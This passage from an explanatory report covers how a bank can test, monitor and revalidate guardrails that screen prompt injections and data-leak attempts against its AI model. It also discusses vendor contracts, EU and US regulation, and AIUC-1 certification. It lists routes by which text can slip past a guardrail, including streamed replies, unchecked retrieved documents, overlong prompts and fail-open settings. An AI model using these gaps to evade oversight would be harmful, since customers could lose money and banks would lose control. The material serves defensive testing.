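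Suppose the assistant will receive 100,000 messages a month, 100 of them hostile. The bank decides it can tolerate a miss rate of 5% and a false-block rate of 1%, which means about five missed attacks and 1,000 wrongly blocked messages a month. It accepts the 1,000 because blocked customers go straight to a member of staff, and it has enough staff to handle them. It accepts the five because customers must confirm every payment in the banking app, and the transaction tool returns only the logged-in customer's records. Without those two controls, five missed attacks a month could be far too many.

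The bank should also write down what the assistant is for. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that Uber uses on its customer-facing assistants. Pal and colleagues tested versions of it on messages for four imaginary assistants, one of them for banking. The guardrail stopped 57.3% of requests outside the assistant's job when it had only a general description of the assistant, 14.5% when it had a list of forbidden requests, and 93.5% when it had a list of permitted requests, which they had revised once after looking at the errors. The test favours the permitted list, because they based the labels on it. But the result makes sense, since nobody can list in advance everything a bank's assistant should not discuss.

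### What to take from the vendor

If the bank installs the same versions on the same hardware, it can accept the vendor's memory figures and its evidence that the components work together. It should also assume that its installation has every known gap the vendor lists. Published comparisons can help it choose two or three products to test.

It has to test the coverage of each route, both error rates and the behaviour of the system when the guardrail fails.

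To find out what else it must redo, the bank lists every difference between its installation and the tested one. The vendor may have tested in English, while some of the bank's customers write in Polish. The bank has also added a payment tool and switched on a detector for account numbers. For each difference, the bank either plans a test or records why none is needed. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* similarly recommends that AI developers report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration instead of once per model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

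The record is useful only if the bank knows which guardrail it tested. Some products make this easy. AWS's *Test your guardrail* says that a numbered version in Amazon's service is a snapshot of the settings, and that later edits don't affect an application until somebody switches it to a new version.

### Routes around the guardrail

Product manuals mention many ways for text to avoid a guardrail, most of them ordinary settings:

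- In the AI gateway from the software company Redpanda, a guardrail has no effect until an administrator attaches it to a model provider. A guardrail with only input policies never checks the replies.
- When a reply streams to the user in pieces, Redpanda's gateway usually checks each batch before releasing it. If a later batch fails, the customer has already read the earlier ones.
- AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains how developers can have the guardrail check only the user's words and skip search results and earlier messages. This may prevent some false blocks, but it leaves retrieved documents unchecked.
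- At Uber, 2.1% of prompts are too long for the guardrail model, and the software rejects them before the model reads them. A bank with a similar limit has to know whether an overlong message then reaches the assistant anyway.

An easy way to check coverage is to set the guardrail to block a harmless made-up phrase, then send that phrase by every route, because a real attack could also get through wherever the phrase does. The bank would type it into the website and the app, hide it in a retrieved document, put it at the end of a very long message and have the model repeat it in a reply. The bank should also try to reach the model from a program that has no permission to do so, which is one of the tests Cisco had not yet run in Atlanta.

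Next, the bank switches the guardrail off and sends the phrase again. A connector from MuleSoft, another software company, waits five seconds by default for an answer from Amazon's guardrail and rejects the request if none comes. An administrator can turn on "Fail Open" to let the request through unchecked instead. The bank might allow questions about fees during a failure, but it should disable payments and transfer customers to staff.

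A faulty policy update is another kind of failure. The company gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) keeps the last working policy if an update doesn't load, and does not start if its first policy is faulty. It also displays the saved policy and the enforced policy separately. Without that display, an administrator could save a stricter rule and wrongly assume it was already being enforced.

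### Building the test set

The bank needs legitimate messages as well as attacks, as Red Hat stresses in its September 2026 guide to testing guardrail configurations. It can take legitimate messages from years of chats between customers and staff, but attacks are harder to find. If one message in a thousand is hostile, staff would have to read about 59,000 random messages to find 59 attacks. A set built only from attacks that the guardrail has already blocked would give it a perfect detection rate. The bank can instead collect attempts from its fraud team, complaints and other banks, and pay outsiders to write new ones that fit its own tools. The set should include attacks that unfold over several messages and attacks hidden in documents.

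Zhou suggests testing for leaks by adding invented customers, with realistic names and record numbers, to the documents and then trying to make the assistant reveal them. If an invented customer appears in the wrong conversation, the assistant has leaked data, but no real customer is harmed.

*Fence* (2026), which describes small guardrails for particular applications, used synthetic messages for training but tested only on real ones that people had labelled. One of its test sets had 154 legitimate queries. Even if a guardrail blocked none of them, its true false-block rate could be as high as 1.9%, so a set of that size could not show that a guardrail met the bank's 1% limit.

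Uber's procedure also excludes messages that prompted a change from the set used to test that change. Near-copies and variants from the same attack campaign must go into the same set. Otherwise, the guardrail could pass by recognising an attack that its developers had just used to adjust it.

### How many cases the bank needs

If the guardrail stops all of 59 randomly chosen attacks, the bank can use the zero-failure formula to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. If the guardrail misses one, the bank needs a sample of 93 attacks. To show with the same confidence that the false-block rate is below 1%, the bank needs 299 legitimate requests with no false block, or 473 with one.

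The bank should choose one of these plans before it starts. Suppose it tests 59 attacks, sees one miss and then adds 34 more to reach 93. A guardrail whose true miss rate is exactly 5% now has two chances to pass:

$$0.95^{59} + 59 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{58} \times 0.95^{34} \approx 0.075$$

The risk of passing such a guardrail has risen from 5% to 7.5%.

A good guardrail can also easily fail the smallest test. The table shows how often a guardrail with a true miss rate of only 2% would pass.

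| Attacks tested | Misses allowed | Chance that the guardrail passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% |
| 208 | 5 | 76% |

All three tests are equally strict about a 5% miss rate, but with 59 attacks the bank would reject this acceptable guardrail more than two thirds of the time. The bank should use about 200 realistic attacks if it can find that many.

The figures apply to one population of attacks at a time. A bank that wants to show a miss rate below 5% separately for typed messages and for poisoned documents needs at least 59 attacks of each kind. The 5% limit also holds only for attacks like those its fraud team and hired testers supplied.

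Testing the guardrail on legitimate messages takes much less work than reading all 473 of them. Nearly every ordinary message is legitimate, so staff can run a random sample of that size through the guardrail and read only the messages it blocks.

### Observe-only running

Several products have an observe-only setting, which engineers often call shadow mode. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls it detect mode, in which the guardrail reports what it finds and takes no action.

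Running a guardrail in observe-only mode is good at exposing mistakes that repeat. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a checker that looks for signs of fabricated text in an AI agent's output, such as repeated wording. On its first day in observe-only mode, the checker raised a false alarm because about ten sources shared a star-rating field. In live use, it would have raised the same false alarm every day. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the checker then ran for 26 days without an alarm. That record is still consistent with a false alarm on about one day in nine. It also provides no evidence that the checker would catch a real fabrication, since it flagged nothing during those days.

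The bank will have the same difficulty with missed attacks. Suppose the guardrail flags 1,100 of the month's 100,000 messages. Staff can read all 1,100 and calculate the false-block rate quite precisely. Any missed attacks are among the other 98,900. If staff read 300 of those at random and find no attack, there could still be almost 1,000 missed attacks, ten times as many as the bank expects in total. To rule out more than five, they would have to read tens of thousands. So the bank should use the observe-only period mainly to measure false blocks, and rely on its labelled attacks to measure misses.

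Staff have a better chance of finding the guardrail's misses if they check the messages where misses are most likely, such as those that scored just below the threshold. At Uber, a stronger model labels a sample of messages without seeing the guardrail's decisions. People then review the cases where the two disagree, along with some where they agree, because both models can make the same mistake. Pal and colleagues also warn against treating the share of messages blocked as an error rate, because a sudden rise may mean either that the guardrail has got worse or that somebody is attacking the system.

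If the assistant is already live, a guardrail in observe-only mode protects nobody. The bank can avoid this by running the whole assistant in the background while staff continue to answer customers, as Zhou recommends for high-risk uses. The assistant writes replies that nobody receives, and its payment tool is connected to a dummy system. However, people who know they are chatting with a human are unlikely to try prompt injections, so this period will include fewer attacks than real use.

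### Deciding

The bank sets its pass marks before the test and gives the decision to someone who didn't build the assistant. Zhou recommends both because even good tests may change nothing if no rule connects a result to an action.

Suppose the guardrail misses one of the 93 attacks, which is a pass, but blocks nine of the 473 legitimate messages, which is a clear fail. Staff read the nine and find that six contain phrases like "ignore my last message", which customers write after a typing mistake but which resemble prompt injections, so they adjust the guardrail. The bank now needs 473 new legitimate messages, because staff used the old ones to design the fix. It also has to rerun the attacks in case the fix lets some through, but it can use the same 93, since nobody consulted them when designing the fix.

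If the guardrail passes both tests, the bank can switch it on for a small share of customers first. Uber does this with each new policy and restores the previous one if the results get worse. Pal and colleagues report that in production, fewer than 1% of legitimate messages are blocked and fewer than 2% of those that should be blocked get through. On their own benchmark, the figures were 3.6% and 4.7%. The bank's live rates will probably differ from its test rates too, and may be worse.

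### How a validation lapses

A validation applies to a particular installation facing particular messages, so it can lapse even if nobody at the bank touches the guardrail.

The most visible cause is a new underlying model. The guardrail's miss rate may stay the same, but the new model may refuse fewer of the attacks that get through. Small changes to a model's instructions can matter as much. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added generic rules to the prompts of a small model that answered questions from documents. The model had passed 26 of 30 test cases before the change and passed only 9 after it. Thirty cases is a small sample, but chance is very unlikely to explain a fall that large. Rewording the instructions of a guardrail's judge could do similar damage.

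An update to the guardrail can fix one problem and cause another. New documents can contain planted instructions, and even harmless passages can change a guardrail's verdict. A new policy or tool can make the old requirements inadequate, even if the guardrail still meets them. For example, if the bank allowed payments without confirmation in the app, a 5% miss rate would no longer be tolerable.

New attacks are harder to notice. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, report on a guardrail from the Chinese company Sangfor that went live on 30 March 2026. By June, the company had found 15 kinds of threat that the guardrail handled badly enough to need new training. One was requests for help with gambling, a gap that a bank might find in its own traffic. The original guardrail caught only 43% of them. Yet it scored 86 out of 100 on a well-known general safety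 benchmark, and later versions, which caught nearly all the gambling requests, scored only a point or two higher. A bank that watched only the general score would have seen neither the problem nor the repair. (Sangfor chose these threats because they were getting past the guardrail, so 43% is not its typical detection rate.)

Sangfor's original version also blocked two thirds of the harmless requests that users had put in the form of a role-play.

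Sangfor now retrains the guardrail for each new threat in 16 to 24 hours, mostly automatically. It releases a new version only if the F1 score on the new threat reaches 95 and no earlier threat's score has fallen by more than five points. This check is sensible for a vendor, but a drop of up to five points could take the bank's own error rates over their limits, so the bank still has to run its own tests.

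When a vendor withdraws a reference design, as NVIDIA did with its safety blueprint, an organisation's own validation results still hold at first. But the organisation no longer gets fixes or new evidence from the vendor, so it should start planning a replacement.

The bank could use these triggers:

| What has changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The underlying model or its instructions | Attacks on the whole assistant, and the check on replies |
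| The guardrail's version, threshold or instructions | Both error rates, then observe-only running beside the old version |
| The bank's policy or the assistant's tools | The list of harms and tolerable rates, the coverage check and any tests that follow from them |
| The document collection | Planted instructions, and both error rates with documents attached |
| A new kind of attack | New cases of that kind, then all the old cases |
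| The vendor withdraws the design | A review of support and known gaps |
| Nothing, for three months | The coverage check and a fresh sample of messages |

To reduce the work of repeating tests, Zhou proposes a fixed set of important cases and past failures that software runs automatically after changes to the model, prompts, search method or documents. The assistant's wording may vary, so the software checks whether a reply broke a rule, not whether it matches the previous one. The bank should add every successful attack to the set.

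How quickly the bank must respond depends on how fast an attack does damage. Clymer and colleagues give their imaginary developer one month to correct a problem, because in their simulation the risk takes about three months to become unacceptable after all the safeguards fail. They say a month would be too slow if an attacker needed only days. A fraudster may need only minutes, so the bank needs a way to switch off the payment tool immediately and investigate afterwards.

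### When nobody may read the messages

The bank may be unable to review live messages if it has promised customers that its staff won't read them. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, Microsoft, October 2026) proposes having another model estimate whether each of the guardrail's decisions was correct.

The estimator receives a message and the guardrail's verdict, but has no access to the guardrail's internal workings. It is trained on public messages whose right answers are known. To simulate the move to unfamiliar traffic, Faulkner and colleagues repeatedly trained the estimator on 12 of 13 public datasets and tested it on the remaining one. They did this for three publicly downloadable guardrails, which stood in for commercial products.

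Their best estimators used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its instructions. The table compares them with the assumption that the guardrail is always right.

| Guardrail | Guardrail's decisions that were right | Estimator's judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% |

The gains were large on average but varied a lot between datasets. For Qwen3Guard, the estimator in the table improved on that assumption in only six of the 13 datasets. Because there are only two possible verdicts, an estimator that marks the guardrail's verdict as wrong is in effect giving the opposite one. So if GPT-5.4 is right 84% of the time, the bank might do better to use it as the guardrail, unless it is too slow or expensive to check every message.

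Smaller estimators also gave each decision a probability of being right. These probabilities were unreliable on unfamiliar data. Even in the best case, they were off by about 20 percentage points on average, so the bank couldn't add them up to estimate its guardrail's overall accuracy. They were more useful for ranking decisions. A company that allowed 15% of its accepted decisions to be wrong could accept the highest-ranked 37.5% to 52% of all decisions, depending on the guardrail, and send the rest to a stronger automatic checker. That error rate gives little assurance to a bank that wants to miss fewer than 5% of attacks.

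Some privacy rules also forbid other models from reading the messages. For that case, Faulkner and colleagues turned each message into a string of ones and zeros with random noise added, which left little useful information. When they allowed 10% of the accepted decisions to be wrong, they could accept 14.4% of decisions for one guardrail and less than 2% for the other two.

CorrectGuard could therefore help the bank choose which decisions to check again, but it can't replace labelled cases. Faulkner and colleagues also haven't tried it on a commercial guardrail or a company's live traffic. The bank would do better to ask some customers for permission to review their chats, and to keep sending its own test attacks.

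### Can a small organisation afford this?

A credit union with two IT staff could reasonably object that it bought a validated design to avoid this work. It can't hire a team of attackers or spend months on labelling. If local validation is too expensive, it may skip testing or go without an assistant that would have helped its members.

The first checks, however, take little time. The check with the made-up phrase takes an afternoon. With Red Hat's free software, a developer can run a guardrail on public test sets on a laptop in under three minutes. In Red Hat's own example, a set of word patterns stopped only 17% of attacks, while a small classifier stopped 82% and blocked fewer legitimate messages. That is enough to reject the word patterns as a main defence, although it doesn't show that the classifier is good enough for a credit union.

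Commey suggests about 100 cases as a practical minimum for a new application, and sets of 50 to 200 that developers can run after every change. If half of 100 cases are attacks and the guardrail stops all 50, the miss rate is probably below 6%, which is close to the bank's target. Fifty legitimate messages are too few to show that the false-block rate is below 1%, but the credit union can run more old messages through the guardrail and read only the blocked ones.

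Organisations would have less work to do in finding attacks if they shared them. *Poly-Guard* already includes test requests based on five policy documents from finance. On two of them, Amazon's guardrail had an average F1 score of about 0.68 and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored zero in every category. Azure probably scored zero mainly because its general filter isn't meant to detect violations of financial rules, but a small lender would want to know this before relying on it for that purpose. An industry association could also maintain a private set of attacks that its members have seen. It would have to keep the set away from vendors, who might otherwise train on it, and each member would still have to test its own routes and legitimate messages.

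The credit union can also reduce what it needs to prove. An assistant that only answers questions about opening hours and fees can't leak a transaction or prepare a payment, so a missed attack does much less harm. The credit union could start with this assistant and add the payment tool once it has tested the guardrail against enough attacks to justify it.

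## Who is answerable when a validated guardrail fails

Suppose the bank from the previous example tests its guardrail thoroughly, and a fraudster still gets a false account number into a payment that the assistant prepares. The customer confirms the payment without noticing and loses $40,000. She will ask the bank for the money, because she has no contract with the guardrail's vendor and has probably never heard of it.

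The bank is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming its software. In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in Canada ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If the bank has to pay, its contracts largely determine whether it can recover anything from the vendor.

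### What the contracts promise

NVIDIA's *Notices*, the legal terms for its enterprise reference architecture, provides the documentation "AS IS" and disclaims all warranties, including fitness for a particular purpose. It gives the user "sole responsibility" for deciding whether the product suits the planned application. It caps NVIDIA's total liability for all claims related to the document at US$100, which is 0.25% of the customer's loss.

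Validation in ISO's sense concerns "a specific intended use", which is close to fitness for a particular purpose. NVIDIA declines to promise that fitness, although a buyer might take "validated" to mean it.

However, the notice covers the document and does not change any warranties on NVIDIA's products. A bank that buys servers or paid support may have better terms for those. But NVIDIA can change the architecture without notice, and it states that information about other companies' products is not a warranty or endorsement of them.

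Other vendors' terms are similar. In many of its validated design guides, Cisco presents the designs "as is", with all faults, makes users solely responsible for how they apply them, and warns that results may vary with factors it did not test. In its marketing, Cisco calls validated designs "the fortified enterprise foundation". NeMo Guardrails is released under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence that also disclaims fitness for a particular purpose. But the licence allows companies that redistribute the software to offer their own warranty, so a bank that gets the framework from an integrator could try to negotiate one.

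Such terms are common because a publisher can't know what its readers will build. If 5,000 companies followed a free design and five of them lost $1 million each, a fully liable publisher would owe $5 million for a document that earned it nothing directly. Under US sales law, a seller who knows the buyer's particular purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement may also be taken to have promised that the product suits that purpose, unless the contract disclaims it, so lawyers routinely add the disclaimer.

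The terms therefore reveal very little about the quality of the testing, since a vendor would probably use the same terms for a design it had tested for a year and one it had never switched on. The terms do show who bears the loss if the testing was inadequate. A vendor with good evidence could still make a narrower promise, for example that a named version with named settings reached a stated detection rate on a stated test set, and that customers will hear about changes in advance. A large bank may be able to get that promise into a contract, but a credit union probably can't.

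### The EU AI Act

The AI Act separates providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include some that affect access to jobs, education and essential services. An assistant that explains bank fees is probably not high-risk, but one that assesses whether a customer qualifies for a loan probably is.

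The provider of a high-risk system must set metrics and thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose, then test the system against them. This is close to validation in ISO's sense. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs.

A bank that builds a loan assistant from a reference design and runs it under its own name is likely to be both provider and deployer. The company that published the design supplied only a plan, so the bank has the duty to test the finished system. If a vendor sells the bank a guardrail as a component of that system, the Act requires a written agreement giving the bank the information and technical access it needs. Free open-source components are mostly exempt.

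These duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Most were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the loan assistant, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already covers.

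Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason for the delay was to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements take effect. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, though they can still show that it doesn't. A European standards body adopts a harmonised standard at the European Commission's request, and the presumption starts once the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A vendor's validated design is not a harmonised standard, so a bank that copies the design exactly gets no presumption from it.

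Another EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, could apply to vendors sooner. It treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim compensation from the maker of a defective product or component without proving negligence, and the maker can't exclude this liability by contract. But the directive only covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it wouldn't help the customer who lost only money, or the bank that repaid her.

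### US bank supervisors

US supervisors address purchased models more directly. In April 2026, three federal agencies, including the Federal Reserve, jointly issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* to replace their 2011 guidance. The agencies call the validation of vendor products "an important element" of managing model risk, whether the bank or an outside party does it. They acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but expect the same principles to apply. Good practice is to understand how the vendor developed the model and how well it performs, keep checking its results, and evaluate any changes made for the bank's own needs.

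The agencies also note that a similar model may present different risks at two banks, as the hospital and the games company found with their identical guardrails. Under this approach, a vendor's test results can contribute to a bank's validation but can't replace it.

The guidance has a large gap, however, because it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. A single guardrail framework could contain a small classifier that is probably covered, a pattern for matching Social Security numbers that isn't, and a language model used as a judge that probably isn't either. The assistant itself is also excluded because it is generative.

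The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies can still act against a bank for breaking the law or for unsafe practices that result from poor management of a model. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announces a planned request for information about banks' use of AI. In the meantime, according to a commentary in American Banker, bankers have to resolve many of their concerns about AI agents on their own.

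The OCC partly filled the gap in November with a framework for its examiners, which applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", the US government's new name for it. The OCC (2026) suggests that examiners focus more on the consequences of a failure than on the sophistication of the technology. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. More serious consequences may call for "more independent validation". But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

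State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published a similar aid. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the aid contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

A separate proposal from September covers all outside suppliers. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. Banks could consider results from auditors and consultants, or join a standard-setting organisation. The agencies also accept that a young technology company may be unable to share everything a bank asks for, and that other factors may compensate. This proposal is also non-binding, and the agencies are taking comments until 16 December, as Newsroom America's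 *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports.

### Defences under state law

Some US states reward companies for following a recognised framework. Texas's AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to do certain things, such as encouraging self-harm or discriminating unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through adversarial testing, for example, or if it does so through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

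This defence would rarely help the bank, because a bank whose guardrail misses a fraudster didn't intend any of the things the law bans. The defence also depends on how the company manages risk and what it finds out about its own system, and a company can follow a reference architecture exactly without having a risk management process.

A 2018 Ohio law covers a situation closer to a guardrail failure. It gives companies a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their written cybersecurity programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A validated design could be part of that programme, but the company still has to maintain the programme and show that it conforms.

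### A claim of 98% accuracy

Vendors face more legal risk from their advertising. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission announced a proposed order against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In independent testing, the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose text.

Workado's error was probably to claim accuracy on more kinds of text than its tool was built to classify. According to the Federal Register (2025), the company claimed more than 98% accuracy "across all types of text" from generative AI programs. It also claimed to have developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained or adjusted the underlying model to classify only academic writing. Strong results on student essays would not have supported the accuracy claim. A guardrail vendor that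 tests on English chat messages and advertises the result for every business use would make the same mistake.

The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations. Law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates the final order to 28 August 2025. Workado may not make claims about the tool's effectiveness unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence, notify eligible customers and report to the FTC on its compliance. The terms the FTC announced included no refund or fine, but later violations could cost up to $53,088 each.

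The case gives buyers of guardrails some protection, since a vendor that publishes a detection rate now has good reason to keep the test records behind it. What counts as reliable evidence is still unsettled, but Crowell & Moring expects it to involve information about a model's training and testing (*FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims*, 2025). The case may also encourage vagueness, because "validated for enterprise use" is much harder to disprove than "98% accurate", which an independent test can contradict. Buyers should give some credit to a vendor that publishes an exact figure, since it takes a risk that its vaguer rivals avoid.

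### AIUC-1

Insurers have an interest in finding out whether AI systems fail, because they pay when an insured one does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched publicly in July 2025, combines insurance with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. In Fortune (2025), co-founder Rune Kvist compared the idea to car crash testing, which he said is done by independent bodies rather than by Toyota.

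The standard covers privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. According to *axigetik*, a reseller's listing on AWS Marketplace, it has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory controls and 65 optional ones. Auditors examine a company's procedures once a year, and testers attack the agent before certification and then at least once a quarter.

AIUC's certificate is more informative than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers only how a company manages AI, because testers attack the company's AI agents. According to Sensiba, one of the auditing firms, the testers look for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and invented answers. The company fixes the problems they find, Sensiba reports on the evidence, and AIUC issues the certificate. The British standards body BSI also audits companies' procedures for the scheme. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*,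 BSI says that certification helps companies show their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment".

As with other validation, that promise rests on tests of a particular setup. If a vendor's support agent is certified and the bank then connects it to a payment tool, the testers have not attacked the bank's version. The bank should check which agent, model versions, tools and data the audit covered. It should also read the results of the attacks, because two agents can hold the same certificate after very different tests.

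AIUC also writes the standard, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, and the company that wants a certificate pays for it. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the issuers of risky securities paid for the ratings. An insurer has a reason to be stricter than a rating agency, because it loses money if it certifies a bad agent and then has to pay a claim.

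The strength of that reason depends on the sums. Suppose a certifier earns a fee of $20,000 and would have to pay $1 million if the agent failed. Ignoring its reputation and the premium, it gains from certifying a doubtful agent as long as the chance of a claim is below

$$\frac{\$20{,}000}{\$1{,}000{,}000} = 2\%$$

If other insurers cover 90% of the loss, the certifier pays only $100,000 and gains as long as the chance of a loss is below 20%. If the certified company buys no insurance, the certifier pays nothing. These figures are invented, but a buyer who relies on the insurance argument should ask whether the agent is insured, for how much, and who would pay. The buyer should also ask whom the policy protects, since a policy that covers the vendor may not pay the bank.

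### Should vendors bear more of the responsibility?

The main argument for shifting responsibility to vendors is that they know more and can fix a problem once for everyone. If 1,000 customers each spend $5,000 discovering that the same credential detector is missing, together they spend $5 million to find what the vendor could have found with a single test. Many customers can't look inside the product. McKenzie (2026), in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, argues that banks are becoming accountable for systems that they did not design and have no real insight into.

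Supervisors have made a similar complaint about core providers, the firms that run banks' central account systems. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that these firms sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt the banks' checks, and that the agencies have proposed overseeing them more. Banks' trade groups want supervisors to go further. The American Bankers Association has asked for shared standards for checking suppliers and for supervisors to examine more suppliers directly (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Banks benefit if somebody else does more of this work, but the argument about duplicated effort is sound, especially for small banks.

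The case for leaving responsibility with deployers is that they decide what the guardrail protects. The vendor doesn't know whether a missed attack means a rude reply or a lost $40,000, and it can't make the bank require confirmation of payments. If the vendor paid for every loss, the bank would have less reason to take that precaution.

Liability for missed attacks could also make guardrails worse for customers. A vendor that had to pay for missed attacks but not for blocking legitimate messages would choose the strictest threshold, even if that blocked many more of them. Developers who give their software away might stop if they had to cover every user's losses from missed attacks.

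Certification is one possible compromise. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank supervisor, is in early talks with trade groups about a body that would certify technology suppliers after voluntary checks, according to *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks* (Lucy, 2026). This could save hundreds of small banks from asking the same supplier the same questions. *The FDIC's fintech certifications end where partnership risks begin* (Mittal, 2026) objects that certifying a supplier can't account for the risks that arise when it works with a particular bank. Both points are right, because a certifier could check the guardrail's version history and published error rates for all banks, but only the bank can check its payment tool.

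It seems fairest to assign each kind of failure to whoever could most easily have prevented it.

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The vendor advertised a detection rate that its tests didn't support | The vendor |
| The vendor changed the guard model without telling customers | The vendor |
| The product description listed a detector that was off by default | The vendor, though a simple test by the bank would have found it |
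| Nobody attached the guardrail to the payment tool | The bank, or the integrator that installed the system |
| The bank allowed payments without confirmation | The bank |
| A new attack got through, within the error rate the bank had accepted | Possibly nobody |

Current contracts leave the bank with most of the cost in every row. Changing the terms for the first two would do the most good, because the bank can't prevent those problems and the vendor can do so cheaply. A contract could make the vendor liable for false test claims and unannounced changes without making it insure every payment.

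The last row remains the bank's problem under almost any arrangement. The bank decided that it could tolerate about five missed attacks a month, so it should expect to pay for some of them. It can set money aside or buy insurance, but it has to read the policy carefully. American Banker cites a report that standard policies leave significant gaps in cover for generative AI, while US lawsuits involving the technology grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. (That is nearly an elevenfold rise, though from a time before most people had used a chatbot.)
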